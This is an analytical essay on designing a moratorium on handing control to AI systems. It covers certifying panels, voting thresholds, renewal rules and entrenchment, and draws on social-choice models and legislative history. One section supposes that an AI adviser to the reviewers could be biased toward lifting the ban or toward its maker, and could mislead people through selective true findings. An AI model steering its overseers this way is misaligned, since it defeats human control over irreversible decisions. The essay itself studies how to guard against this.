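Instead of reviewing a ban at fixed times, drafters could end it when a condition is met. The Future of Life Institute's Statement, for example, requires broad scientific consensus that superintelligence is safe and controllable. The cloning debate suggests that such a condition may never be met. Lockhart's committee expected disagreement to continue whatever parliament did. It found many arguments for and against stem cell research "speculative", and sometimes couldn't separate scientific arguments from moral ones. Embryonic stem cells had not yet led to a clinical trial. If the law had required consensus, researchers would have had to keep waiting.

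The committee instead weighed the potential benefits against the objections, and held that the more people's ethical views differ, the weaker the case for making something a crime. This is a bad test for succession. Someone who objects to embryo research can refuse to donate embryos or work in the laboratory, but nobody could opt out of a handover, so widespread disagreement about succession is a reason to keep the ban.

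Scientists could still reach consensus on narrower questions, such as how often a test for hidden motives gives the wrong answer. They couldn't settle whether AI systems ought to rule, because that also depends on values. A workable condition would let scientists certify the facts and leave the decision to a vote. Each certificate should also apply to only one system, because AI companies replace their models within months and evidence about one model may not hold for the next.

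Few people qualified to serve as certifiers are neutral. Many experts on advanced AI have worked for the companies that build it, and others have made their careers by warning about it. A panel could include both groups and publish dissenting opinions, but if it required unanimity, a single member could keep the ban in place indefinitely.

Drafters also can't foresee which tests will make sense in 20 years. People who sign long contracts have a similar problem. A wartime blackout could make a lease on a neon sign worthless to the tenant, even if neither party considered war when signing. Contract law offers several ways to bind people now to a decision that someone will make later, with more information. The parties can agree to a general standard, such as "reasonable care", and leave its application until a dispute arises. They can name an arbitrator, or promise to renegotiate if circumstances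 change. They can also set limits in advance on what the later decision can be.

A moratorium could combine these devices. Its text would set a general standard for successors, name the bodies that appoint the certifying panel, and let the panel choose the tests. If the panel certified a system, governments would have to consider the evidence and vote on whether to lift the ban, but they could still vote to keep it.

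Flexible terms risk favouring whoever is powerful when they are interpreted. If a few AI companies dominated the economy by then, they might persuade the panel to adopt easy tests. It would be safer to fix the appointment rules and the list of forbidden acts, and leave only the tests flexible.

### AI advice to the reviewers

Reviewers would probably need AI to understand the evidence. A successor's code and records could be far too long for people to read, and other AI systems might find faults that human inspectors would miss. But an AI adviser might be biased towards ending the ban, or might have learned to favour the company that built it. It could mislead reviewers without lying, by choosing which of thousands of true findings to present first.

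The reviewers could consult systems from rival developers and ask some of them to argue for keeping the ban. This would help against one company's bias, but less against a bias that all the systems shared, such as a preference for giving AI more authority. Reviewers could also ask for evidence that people can check themselves, such as an experiment that a human team can repeat.

Another safeguard would be to divide the reviewers into two panels at random and give only one of them AI advice. If the panels reached different conclusions, the advised panel would have to explain its reasons to the other without the AI's help. Reasons that convinced the unadvised panel would be more likely to rest on evidence than on the AI's skill at persuasion. This could still fail, because people can pass on a misleading argument that they believe.

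It could also reject good advice. Bentham's Bulldog expects people's remaining moral errors to be the ones they least want to hear about, so a wise adviser might persuade neither panel. Some evidence that an AI is trustworthy may also be too complicated for any person to check without help. Reviewers who refused to rely on such evidence would be harder to manipulate, but they might never be able to recommend lifting the ban.

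## How large a majority should it take to lift the ban?

If reviewers recommend ending a moratorium on AI succession, their recommendation still has to pass a vote. A low threshold makes hasty succession more likely, because a bare majority could end the ban in a single bad year. But if the threshold is high, a small minority can keep the ban whatever anyone has learned, which makes a permanent human-favouring default more likely. Economists have modelled votes on irreversible choices, and their models mostly favour a threshold above one half. How far above depends on assumptions that often fit succession badly.

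### The case for a bare majority

For a choice between two options, May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that simple majority is the only rule that meets four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets them out:

- The rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- It treats all voters alike, so the result stays the same if two people swap ballots.
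- It treats both options alike, so the result flips if everyone changes sides.
- It responds to votes, so if there is a tie and one person changes sides, that person's new side wins.

Dasgupta and Maskin, in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, defend simple majority with a similar set of conditions.

A two-thirds requirement for lifting the ban favours keeping it. In a chamber of 100, 34 members could keep the ban against the wishes of 66. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this can be justified when there is a good reason to presume in favour of one option, as courts presume that a defendant is innocent. There is a fair case for presuming in favour of a ban on succession because, of the two possible mistakes, only wrongly lifting the ban would be irreversible.

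Another argument for a simple majority comes from Condorcet, an 18th-century French theorist of voting. If voters judge a factual question independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. In a legislature of 101 members who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each member is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is nearly always wrong.

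Under Condorcet's assumptions, a small majority would be enough even if the stakes were very unequal. Suppose, as in the first section, that successors have a 60 per cent chance of being good, and that good ones are worth 100 and bad ones −1,000. Lifting the ban is then worthwhile once the odds that they are good pass 10 to 1. The odds start at 1.5 to 1, and each vote in the supporters' lead multiplies them by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A lead of five votes brings them to about 11 to 1, so a vote of 53 to 48 would suffice.

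But legislators do not judge independently. Suppose the 101 members took their opinions from five advisers, each right 60 per cent of the time, with about 20 members following each adviser. A vote of about 80 to 20 would represent only four opinions against one, which isn't enough evidence to lift the ban. All five advisers would have to agree, so the vote would have to be unanimous. Requiring a large majority is therefore partly a safeguard against votes that look independent but aren't, which is a serious worry if most legislators consult the same few AI systems.

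### The cost of losing and the cost of agreeing

Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, ask what rule people would choose before they knew which side of future votes they would be on. In their model, the best rule has the lowest sum of external costs and decision-making costs. External costs are what people lose when others make decisions against their interests. These costs fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity because everyone has a veto. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rise as more people have to agree.

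At one extreme, any one person could act for the whole group. If any resident could order road repairs at the town's expense, each would get most of the benefit of the repairs they ordered but pay only a small share of the cost, so the town would spend far too much on roads. Without a moratorium, succession follows roughly this rule, since any government or company able to hand over control to AI may do so.

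At the other extreme, unanimity encourages people to hold out. Each voter can demand most of a proposal's benefit in return for consent, because its supporters can't replace a voter who asks for too much, as they could if they needed only some of the group. Under the treaty on the book's website, any one of perhaps 190 states could block an end to the ban, so a small state could hold out for a large share of what the others expected to gain. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter of their book, Buchanan and Tullock call such costs the only rational economic reason to accept less than unanimity.

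They make an exception for decisions that could do someone severe harm, such as changes to basic property rights. The external costs of these decisions stay high until nearly everyone has to agree, so people may prefer no collective action to action under a weaker rule. Their example is a zoning board that needs the consent of almost all the neighbours before it changes the permitted use of a plot. Succession could do more harm than any zoning decision, so this reasoning supports requiring near-unanimity to lift the ban.

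The case for requiring a large majority holds only if leaving things as they are is tolerable. Buchanan and Tullock count the loss from failing to reach an agreement as a decision-making cost. Bentham's Bulldog, who thinks permanent human rule would forfeit more than 99 per cent of the future's possible value, would consider that loss enormous. The framework helps organise the disagreement, but it can't settle it without an estimate of what continued human rule is worth.

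### Two votes on an irreversible project

Neither argument so far depends on whether people can vote again. Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, study groups that can postpone an irreversible decision and vote on it a second time.

Their model has two periods. In each, a project has a certain chance of suiting each person, 50 per cent in the main case, regardless of whether it suited them before. The project pays 1 per period to people it suits and nothing to the others, and it costs everyone *c* per period. At the first vote, people know whether the project suits them now but not whether it will suit them later. If the project passes, it runs for both periods and nobody can stop it. If it fails, they learn their new preferences and vote again under the same rule.

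Without a second vote, people whom the project suits now expect to gain 1.5 − 2*c* over the two periods, and the others expect 0.5 − 2*c*. Everyone therefore supports a project that costs less than 0.25 and opposes one that costs more than 0.75, and the two groups disagree when the cost is in between. If every cost from 0 to 1 is equally likely, simple majority is the best rule, because winners gain as much on average as losers lose.

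People behave differently at a first vote when they expect a second. In a large group with simple majority rule, a project that fails the first vote has about an even chance of passing the second.

When a bad project costs 0.8, the people it suits today expect to lose 0.1 if it passes now. If it fails, there is an even chance that it will pass in the second period, when it may not suit them, so they expect to lose 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.15. They therefore vote for a project that they expect to make them worse off, because they at least get the benefit today. A good project that costs 0.2 has the opposite problem. The people it doesn't suit today expect to gain 0.1 if it passes now, but 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.15 if they wait, so they vote against it.

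A two-thirds rule largely prevents both mistakes. In a large group, a project that fails the first vote will almost never win two thirds later, so voters gain almost nothing by waiting. Everyone therefore accepts the good project and rejects the bad one.

Messner and Polborn prove that, if all costs are equally likely, the best rule lies between 7/11 (about 64 per cent) and two thirds, apart from rounding. Simple majority is then the worst rule in the range, even worse than unanimity. These results depend on the mix of projects. If every project cost exactly 0.25, simple majority would be best.

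An individual can never lose by having the option to wait, but a group can. In a council of 15, the size of the one in the website's treaty, the formulas of Messner and Polborn give these average gains per member:

| Procedure | Average gain |
|---|---|
| One final vote, simple majority | 0.214 |
| Two votes, with 10 of 15 needed | 0.196 |
| Two votes, simple majority | 0.166 |

Ten of 15 is the best rule when there are two votes, but it still does worse than one final vote. In very large groups this gap disappears. The result is better read as a warning about bargaining, because legislators who disliked succession might vote for it early if they expected the next parliament to approve it on worse terms. Drafters shouldn't conclude that one final vote on succession is best, since that would mean either handing over control now or banning it forever on today's evidence.

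Messner and Polborn find that a lower bar isn't safe even if people can sometimes reverse the decision. When there is some chance that the group can end the project after the first period, and ending it takes the same majority as starting it, the best rule lies between 7/11 and 3/4. A high bar still helps the group choose projects whose benefits exceed their costs. So even if Bentham's Bulldog were right that humans could keep a legal way to retake control, that wouldn't be a good reason for a lower threshold.

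Some ordinary laws already have nearly this much protection. Messner and Polborn cite an estimate by Tullock that changing a law in the United States is roughly as hard as winning 60 per cent of the votes in a single house. A moratorium passed as an ordinary American statute would therefore have protection close to the bottom of their range, even without a special clause.

### Voting again and again

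A model with two equally weighted periods is a poor fit for a choice whose effects could last for millions of years. *Brexit* (Moldovanu and Rosar 2021) models a large electorate that votes repeatedly on whether to leave a union. Leaving is final, while a vote to remain only postpones the decision. In each period, a share *s* of voters would gain from leaving. Leaving gives them a utility of 1 for that period and everyone else 0, while remaining gives everyone one half. Both the size of this share and the voters in it are drawn at random each period.

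If people could return after leaving, the best policy would be to follow the majority each time. Because they can't, remaining also has option value. People should leave only if *s* is at least one half plus that option value. Call this cutoff *p*. The option value is the discount factor *d*, the weight people give to the next period compared with this one, multiplied by the average amount by which support will fall short of *p* next time. (If support exceeds *p*, the shortfall counts as zero.)

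Suppose that every level of support from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. The average shortfall is then *p*²/2, so

*p* = 1/2 + *dp*²/2,

and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (1 − √(1 − *d*)) / *d*.

| Discount factor *d* | Support needed to leave | Average number of votes until support is high enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59 per cent | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 76 per cent | 4.2 |
| 0.99 | 91 per cent | 11 |

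The more weight people give the future, the closer the best rule comes to unanimity. People who care equally about every generation would use a discount factor close to 1, and the formula would then require almost everyone to agree to lift the ban, which would make it permanent in any real society.

The example exaggerates how much opinion changes. If support for succession ranged only from 30 to 70 per cent, with every level equally likely, the best cutoff at *d* = 0.99 would be 66 per cent. As *d* approached 1, the best cutoff would approach 70 per cent, the highest support that ever occurs. Nobody could then lift a ban that required 75 per cent. Drafters should therefore estimate the highest support they could realistically expect if the evidence for succession were good, and set the cutoff somewhat below it.

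The required majority should also depend on how often people will vote. For someone who discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, the formula gives a cutoff of 91 per cent with yearly votes, 76 per cent with a vote every ten years, and 68 per cent with a vote every 25 years. The cutoff should be lower when votes are rarer because a missed chance to lift the ban does more harm when the next vote is further away. These figures assume that support stays the same between votes and then changes at random.

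If average support is below half, the best policy in the model may be permanent human rule, because leaving it would make the average person worse off. With average support of 45 per cent, this happens once *d* passes about 0.91. But the model assumes that people already know the long-run average, which is what they would most need to find out about AI successors.

### When is too low a bar worse than too high a bar?

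Moldovanu and Rosar show that an electorate can choose to leave even when everyone would rather remain forever. Suppose average support is 40 per cent and people care a lot about the future. Those who would gain from leaving today know they would probably lose from it later. But if they expect a majority to vote to leave soon anyway, they may as well do so now and enjoy today's gain. If everyone reasons this way, the expectation comes true. People who think AI succession is inevitable have a similar reason to support it early, on whatever terms they can get.

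The loss grows as people care more about the future. For one distribution of the kind Moldovanu and Rosar use, with average support of 40 per cent, the average person can lose about 9.5 units under simple majority at *d* = 0.99 and about 99.5 at *d* = 0.999, where one unit is the most anyone can gain from leaving in a single period. A modest supermajority would prevent this. The threshold must be above about 65 per cent at *d* = 0.9 but only about 52 per cent at *d* = 0.99, because people who care more about the future are already more reluctant to leave.

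In the model, setting the bar too high does much less harm than setting it too low. In a society where leaving would be good on average, the loss stays below one unit no matter how much the future counts. Even people who would lose from leaving today expect to gain from it later. Some of them therefore vote to leave when the bar is so high that another chance may not come for a long time.

This is a strong argument for erring on the high side, but it depends on opponents expecting to change places with supporters. Many opponents of succession, such as people attached to human descent, would probably vote against lifting the ban every time. If they were a quarter of the electorate and the bar were 80 per cent, the ban would never end. If succession were worth 0.6 per period to the average person and human rule 0.5, the loss from a permanent ban would be about 10 units at *d* = 0.99 and 100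 at *d* = 0.999, as large as the loss from rushing in the earlier example.

The case for a high bar therefore has to rest, as in the first section, on how bad the wrong successors could be.

### Making a wide margin final

Before the Brexit referendum, Nigel Farage, who campaigned to leave the European Union, said that a 52–48 result would be "unfinished business by a long way". If the remain side won by two thirds to one third, he said, that would end the matter. Moldovanu and Rosar turn this into a voting rule. Either side wins permanently if it gets a large enough majority, such as two thirds. If neither does, the country remains in the union for now and votes again later.

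This rule prevents the rush to leave, whatever margin it requires, if remaining forever is best and people care enough about the future. In the example with average support of 40 per cent, "enough" means that *d* is above about 0.89. If voters feared that a later electorate would leave unwisely, they would eventually use a majority against leaving to settle the question for good. Remaining today would then no longer lead to leaving soon, so people who stood to gain from leaving would have no reason to rush.

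The rule also treats the two options more equally, which Moldovanu and Rosar think might make it easier to adopt. It breaks May's condition about responding to votes, since one person changing sides usually has no effect when neither side is near the required margin.

For a moratorium on succession, the rule has a serious flaw. Williams reports that the public strongly dislikes the idea of handing control to AI, so an early vote could easily produce a two-thirds majority against succession. That would make human rule permanent before anyone had learned much about possible successors, which would defeat the purpose of a provisional ban. A milder version would let a wide defeat postpone the next vote by, say, 20 years, discouraging constant campaigning while still allowing a later vote.

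Moldovanu and Rosar also acknowledge that the rule works only if people can commit to remaining. A later parliament might ignore the commitment. A commitment to leave would be much easier to keep if the AI systems in charge enforced it.

### One impatient member, one patient member

James Madison conceded in *The Federalist* that requiring more than a majority might be an "obstacle generally to hasty and partial measures", though he preferred majority rule for other reasons. Chan and Suen (2012), in *Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?*, quote the remark and test the idea with a model of a committee that gathers evidence before it decides. All members see the same evidence. At any time, each can vote for one of two options or abstain and wait for more evidence. An option wins as soon as enough members vote for it. Members differ in which option they lean towards and in how much they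 dislike waiting.

In a hypothetical panel of three, two members lean in opposite directions, but both would like more evidence. The third just wants to finish and will support whichever option looks slightly better at the moment. Under majority rule, either of the first two can win with the third member's vote, so each has a reason to act before the evidence shifts in the other's favor and the other acts first. The panel may decide almost immediately, and its choice may have very little to do with which option is better.

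The same thing can happen in a group of any size under simple majority, even if only one member is extremely impatient. Members who care little about the result can have the same effect if gathering evidence costs them time or money. A higher threshold protects the group because one such vote is no longer enough. For a council of 15, Chan and Suen's results guarantee the following:

| Votes needed | Very impatient members the council can have without rushing | Very patient members it can have without endless delay |
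|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 7 |
| 10 | 4 | 5 |
| 12 | 8 | 3 |
| 15 | 14 | 0 |

A single very patient member can stall the council only if all 15 have to agree. If about a quarter of a group is very impatient and another quarter very patient, Chan and Suen find that a threshold between five eighths and three quarters avoids both problems. *Deliberating Collective Decisions* (Chan, Suen and colleagues, 2018), a later version of the work, likewise finds that rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions. But Chan and Suen show that when members differ only in their preferences, or only in their patience, most of them prefer a simple majority to a supermajority.

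The danger of a rush applies less directly to an ordinary moratorium. In Chan and Suen's model, choosing either option ends the discussion, so each side can try to win first. Under a moratorium, only a vote to lift the ban would be final. The ban's defenders couldn't win early, because their opponents could always ask for another vote. Moldovanu and Rosar's rule would let the defenders win early, so it could bring back the race, although its high threshold would give some protection.

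If a treaty requires every member's consent to lift the ban, one government that never considers the evidence strong enough can keep the ban in place forever. That government needn't be unreasonable or want anything in return for its consent. Among 190 governments, at least one would very likely hold out this way.

Discussion before a vote may make the exact threshold less important. *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds and unanimity rules in a series of experiments. The rules led to significantly different decisions when people couldn't talk before voting, as theory predicts, but talking reduced those differences and improved decisions under every rule. A small council might benefit from discussion too, but billions of voters couldn't hold that kind of discussion, and governments with opposed interests might not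 share what they knew.

### What the models leave out

Moldovanu and Rosar count only the voters' welfare. After succession, most of the welfare in the world might belong to AI systems that had no vote. It's easy to add a rough allowance for this to their formula. Suppose that succession also brings the successors, or anyone else without a vote, a benefit worth *b* per voter in each period. With every level of support equally likely, the best cutoff becomes

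*p* = (1 − √(1 − *d*(1 − 2*b*))) / *d*.

At *d* = 0.99, a benefit of 0.05 lowers the cutoff from 91 to 68 per cent, and 0.1 lowers it to 55 per cent. If *b* is −0.05, because succession harms beings who can't vote, the best policy is never to lift the ban. Small differences in the long-run value of succession therefore affect the cutoff more than anything else in the formula. Nobody can yet estimate that value well enough to justify choosing 68 per cent over 91.

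The models also assume that most people have strong views. A vote counts the same whether the voter cares a little or a lot, so a majority with a small or temporary interest can outvote a minority with a large one. A supermajority rule helps correct this. But in one of Moldovanu and Rosar's examples, only 20 per cent of people have extreme views and most of the others are nearly indifferent. The typical voter is then more cautious than someone weighing everyone's welfare would be, and simple majority is the best available rule. If most people turned out to have mild opinions about succession, the case for a supermajority rule would be weaker.

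The least realistic assumption is that preferences change at random. Messner and Polborn find that the more closely people's later preferences match their earlier ones, the closer the best rule is to simple majority. If preferences never change, waiting has no benefit and simple majority is best. Moldovanu and Rosar consider a society in which individuals mostly keep their views but total support still rises and falls as much as before. A supermajority is then more important, because people who would gain from leaving now also expect to gain later, which makes them more eager to leave.

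If people learned over several decades that certain AI systems were trustworthy, support for lifting the ban would probably rise gradually and mostly stay high. If support jumped after an AI cured a common disease, it might fall again within a year. Both could produce a two-thirds majority, but only the gradual rise would be good evidence that people had learned something lasting about the successors. A fixed threshold can't distinguish between the two, but requiring the same majority twice, several years apart, would help.

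## Should renewing and lifting the ban take the same majority?

The thresholds in the previous section were for a ban that stays in force until enough people vote to lift it. If the ban has an expiry date, a two-thirds rule can do the opposite of what its drafters wanted. If renewing a moratorium on AI succession takes two thirds of a legislature, the moratorium will end even when 55 per cent of members want to keep it. With the same threshold for lifting a moratorium that has no expiry date, the moratorium will continue even when 60 per cent want it lifted.

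*Special Majorities Rationalized* (Goodin and List 2003) explains that an ordinary supermajority rule always favours a default outcome, which wins if its rival falls short. The default is usually the existing state of affairs, but drafters can choose any outcome. Because the default can win with far less support than its rival needs, drafters have to justify the choice of default as well as the size of the majority.

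### Four combinations

The table assumes a legislature of 100 members, all voting.

| If nothing passes | Votes needed to change that | Votes against the ban that are enough to end it | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ban continues | 51 to lift it | 51 | Hasty succession, if opinion swings briefly |
| The ban continues | 67 to lift it | 67 | Permanent human-favouring default |
| The ban lapses | 51 to renew it | 50 | Hasty succession, by accident or by choice |
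| The ban lapses | 67 to renew it | 34 | Hasty succession, even against the majority's wishes |

When a simple majority decides and all 100 members of a chamber vote, the default hardly matters, since ending the ban takes 51 votes if it continues by default and 50 if it lapses by default. The default matters much more when a vote never takes place or when two bodies have to agree. In a parliament where 60 per cent of one house and 45 per cent of the other support the ban, the first house can refuse to lift a ban that continues by default, while the second can refuse to renew one that lapses by default. Each additional body whose consent is needed makes the default harder to overturn, which is the central idea of veto-player theory.

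Absences can also strengthen the default. In the US Senate, ending debate on most matters takes three fifths of all senators, or 60 votes. If the rule counted only senators who voted, 31 votes could be enough, because 51 senators make a quorum (Davis, Heitshusen and Palmer 2010, *Proposals to Change the Operation of Cloture in the Senate*). A rule for lifting the moratorium should therefore count all members, so that a small group can't end it when few attend. But if a rule for renewal counted all members, every absence would help to end the ban.

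The fourth combination is the most dangerous, though people might propose it in good faith because they think such a drastic law should have broad support. Bruce Ackerman's plan for emergency powers, which would require a larger majority at each renewal, relies on the same reasoning. It makes sense for emergency powers because a growing minority veto limits what the government can do. Under a moratorium on succession, the minority would be using its veto to permit something irreversible. If renewal took 60 per cent the first time, then 70, then 80, the share of members needed to end the ban would fall from just over 40 per cent to just over 20.

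### Two thirds to lift, one third to renew

A moratorium could expire every ten years unless renewed, and also have a procedure for lifting it early. If both lifting and renewal took two thirds of a 100-member legislature, opponents would need 67 votes to end the ban in the ninth year but only 34 in the tenth, so they would wait. Renewal by simple majority would narrow the gap, but opponents who waited would still need only 50 votes.

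To protect the ban equally at all times, drafters would have to let 34 members renew it, because 34 could already block an early vote to lift it. In general, if lifting the ban takes a share *x* of the votes, renewing it should take about 1 − *x*. So the two majorities should be the same only if both are one half.

Letting a third of the members renew the ban gives that third no more power than requiring two-thirds to lift it. Anyone who finds the renewal rule undemocratic should probably object to the two-thirds rule as well. The expiry date would still be useful, because at least 34 members would have to vote for the ban in public every ten years, and it would end if they no longer cared enough to do so. An accident could still prevent the vote, so this arrangement would need the automatic short extensions described earlier.

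Drafters could instead try to treat both sides equally by requiring two thirds to keep the ban and two thirds to end it. Goodin and List show that no rule can give minorities a veto, treat both options alike, and produce a result whenever the vote isn't exactly tied. Simple majority provides no minority veto, and an ordinary supermajority rule doesn't treat the options alike. Requiring two thirds for either option would often leave the question undecided, but a handover would still have to be either legal or illegal the next day.

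Goodin and List suggest that courts could settle undecided questions, or that each member of a federation could decide for itself. Letting each country decide would be reckless here, since one country's handover could expose every other country to the AI systems it had put in charge. A better option would be an intermediate law. The ban would continue in full with 67 votes for it, and a handover would become legal with 67 votes against it. Any result in between would allow research and limited trials but still forbid a handover, the one decision nobody could reverse. Opponents of the ban would therefore gain something by winning 60 votes.

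### Thresholds that fall over time

People will know least about possible successors in a moratorium's early years, so drafters might make the ban hardest to lift then. For example, lifting it could require 80 per cent of the votes in the first decade, 70 in the second, 60 in the third and a simple majority after that. This would seem to protect against hasty succession early on and a permanent default in favour of humans later. But people who know the threshold will fall can start planning for it on the first day.

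The Catholic Church tried letting the threshold for electing a pope fall during a long conclave. Cardinals had traditionally needed a two-thirds majority, but in 1996 John Paul II let them use an absolute majority if they reached a stalemate (Religion News Service, 1996). They could do so after 13 days and 33 or 34 ballots, according to the Archdiocese of Baltimore's *Pope says two-thirds majority always needed to elect pope*. With 120 cardinals voting, a candidate would need 80 votes at first but could eventually win with 61.

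Thomas Reese, a Jesuit who criticised the change, explains the problem in the National Catholic Reporter. If 61 cardinals agreed on a candidate on the first day, they would have no reason to compromise, because they could win by waiting less than two weeks. Their opponents would know this too, and Reese expected them to give in early rather than cause a scandal and annoy the next pope. The threshold would in effect be 61 from the start, even if nobody invoked the new rule.

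The cardinals held only one conclave under that rule, in 2005, and elected Joseph Ratzinger on the second day. Some of them later said they had been very aware that anyone who came near a majority would be hard to stop. This fits Reese's argument, though a popular candidate might have won quickly under any rule. As Benedict XVI, Ratzinger restored the two-thirds requirement in 2007. In the decree (Holy See, 2007), he cited petitions to bring back the traditional rule and did not mention the argument about waiting. His version limits the choice to the two leading candidates after a long deadlock. Reese points out that if neither can reach two thirds, the cardinals can't turn to a compromise candidate.

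In January 1995 Tom Harkin, a Democratic senator from Iowa, proposed a similar change in the US Senate. A minority of senators can block a bill by prolonging debate, a tactic called a filibuster, unless 60 senators vote for cloture, which ends the debate. Harkin's amendment, printed in the Congressional Record's *Amending Paragraph 2 of Rule XXV* (1995), would have lowered the requirement by three votes after each failed attempt, from 60 to 57, then 54, then 51. He calculated that opponents could still delay a bill for 19 working days at one stage and for 57 over its whole passage.

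In the Congressional Record (1995) for the next day, Harry Reid of Nevada objected that the plan would end the filibuster, because any majority leader could schedule four votes. Carl Levin of Michigan argued that senators compromise because the majority usually needs some of the minority's votes. Where a majority is sure to win eventually, he said, "it is necessary only to possess the keys to the bulldozer". Levin also noted that 16 senators could request a cloture vote. A small group could therefore lose three votes on purpose to bring the threshold down to 51, then make the bill more attractive and win the fourth.

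The Senate rejected Harkin's plan 76 to 19. He proposed it again in 2010, when his party was in the majority. Roll Call's *Harkin Reintroduces Measure to Weaken Filibuster* (2010) reports that he expected his party to be in the minority again one day.

A bloc that wanted AI succession could exploit a falling threshold in the same way. If it had the support of 55 per cent of legislators, it would only have to keep that share until the threshold fell below it. Meanwhile, it could prepare for a handover, and it would have little reason to offer its opponents concessions such as longer trials or a guaranteed share of resources for humans. Opponents who expected to lose the vote in the fourth decade might accept a bad deal as early as the second.

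However, waiting 30 years is much harder than waiting 13 days. Legislators retire, coalitions break up, and new evidence can change people's minds. A slowly falling threshold would therefore give more protection than the papal rule did. But it would give the least protection against a bloc led by wealthy companies, which can outlast any legislator.

To make a falling threshold safer, drafters should never let a failed vote lower it, since that would reward people for forcing votes they expect to lose. They could also set a floor well above one half. Senator Bob Dole endorsed a plan with such a floor in 1971, when cloture took two thirds of the senators voting. The requirement would have dropped by one vote with each attempt, but never below three fifths. With 100 senators voting, it would have fallen from 67 on the first attempt to 60 on the eighth, so a group of 55 would have gained nothing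 by waiting.

The threshold could also fall in response to evidence instead of on a fixed schedule. A certifying panel might find, for example, that a test for hidden motives had reliably predicted how AI systems behaved in later trials, and each such finding could lower the threshold by five percentage points. People who wanted succession would then have a reason to fund good research, but also a reason to influence the panel. Under a fixed schedule, the threshold would fall even if the ban had prevented all useful research.

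### Two votes with an election between them

Harkin thought a minority should be able to slow a bill down but not stop it. Robert Byrd of West Virginia replied that a minority is sometimes right, and that the Senate ought to stop a bad bill. Harkin's argument is stronger for ordinary laws, because a later majority can repeal them. A decision to allow AI succession could not be undone later, even if the minority that opposed it turned out to be right, so Byrd's argument is stronger there. Still, a well-designed delay can provide much of the protection of a higher threshold.

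Some constitutions already use delay in this way. Sweden's parliament can amend the constitution by simple majority, but it has to pass the same text twice, with a general election between the votes. Finland requires a simple majority in the first vote, then two thirds in the parliament elected next. Finnish legislators can skip the wait if five sixths of them declare the matter urgent.

Requiring a second vote could make it much less likely that a passing enthusiasm ends the ban. Suppose each election has a 10 per cent chance of producing a majority for lifting the ban because of such an enthusiasm, independently of earlier results. If one vote is enough, the chance that the ban ends this way within 12 elections, or roughly half a century, is about 72 per cent. If two successive parliaments have to agree, the chance falls to about 10 per cent.

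Support based on lasting evidence would probably survive until the second vote, so requiring two votes would usually delay a justified handover by only one parliamentary term. A two-thirds rule could block a steady 60 per cent majority forever. A second vote is therefore a better protection against brief enthusiasm, because it adds much less to the risk that a default favouring humans becomes permanent.

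Requiring two successive parliaments to approve lifting the ban, with an election between them, gives little protection against a lasting mistake. If voters relied for decades on AI systems that misled them about the successors, both parliaments would probably make the same error. Voters might also choose the second parliament mainly for its policies on tax or housing, so its approval would be weak evidence of their views on succession. And a government could call an early election to shorten the wait, so drafters would need to set a minimum interval of several years. They should leave out Finland's exception, which allows a five-sixths vote to skip the wait for urgent changes, because a passing enthusiasm might produce that majority.

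An open-ended delay, by contrast, would let each side try to exhaust the other. Wawro (2010), in testimony to the Senate, described how majorities in an earlier period could defeat filibusters by wearing opponents down. A majority smaller than two thirds could usually win if it cared more about the bill than the minority did, with civil rights bills the main exception. Such contests can be a reasonable way to measure how strongly people feel about ordinary laws. On succession, a small, committed movement might outlast a public that was opposed but busy with other things. With two scheduled votes, persistence between them would matter less.

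### Who can change the threshold?

Requiring a two-thirds majority to lift the ban doesn't protect the ban if a simple majority can repeal that requirement. Opponents with 55 of 100 votes could lower the threshold to 51 and lift the ban the same day.

The US Senate's rules appear to prevent this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Amending Senate Rules at the Start of a New Congress, 1953-1975*, ending debate on most matters takes 60 votes, but ending debate on a rule change takes two thirds of the senators voting. Harkin's plan would have kept that exception. However, Davis and colleagues describe a way round it, which opponents call the "nuclear" option. The presiding officer declares, contrary to the written rule, that a simple majority can end debate, and a simple majority then upholds the decision. In 2013 and 2017 senators got the same result for nominations, but the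 presiding officer applied the written rule and a simple majority overturned that ruling. The Orrin G. Hatch Foundation (2022) notes that ending debate on nominations no longer takes 60 votes. A threshold for lifting a moratorium would therefore need a court, or some other body outside the legislature, to enforce it.

*Choosing How to Choose* (2004), by the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson, examines which voting rules would survive a vote on themselves. In their model, people don't know which future proposals they will support, but they do know how likely they are to want change. The more likely they are to want it, the lower the threshold they prefer. Barberà and Jackson call a constitution self-stable if no other voting rule could win enough support to replace the one it uses.

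Suppose 55 members of a 100-member legislature want the threshold for lifting the ban to be 51 votes, and the other 45 want it to be 67. If each threshold also applies to changes to itself, the legislature would keep whichever one the drafters had chosen. The 45 don't have the 51 votes needed to raise a 51-vote threshold, and the 55 don't have the 67 needed to lower a 67-vote threshold. But if 51 votes were enough to change the 67-vote threshold, the 55 would replace it at once.

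The rule for changing a threshold should therefore be at least as demanding as the threshold itself. Making them identical doesn't always produce stability, because Barberà and Jackson prove that in some societies no voting rule survives if it also governs changes to the rules. If ordinary decisions and rule changes can have different thresholds, a self-stable combination always exists. One way to guarantee it is to require unanimity for any change and choose a threshold that at least one member likes best, since that member will veto every alternative. Unanimity would have a serious drawback for a moratorium, because a single member could preserve a threshold that everyone else had come to regret.

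The same protection has to cover anything else that affects how hard the ban is to lift, including its expiry date, the number of members and the definition of succession. MIRI's first draft treaty lacks this protection for its computing limit, which a simple majority of its council can raise.

The same rule should also apply to raising the threshold. If 51 members could change it from 67 votes to 90, a legislature frightened by an accident could make the ban nearly impossible for later legislatures to lift. Even a 67-vote requirement might be too easy to meet, because the public strongly dislikes the idea of handing control to AI. Drafters could require a second vote after an election here too, so that a temporary swing in opinion could neither make the ban permanent nor end it.

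## Should any part of the ban be beyond amendment?

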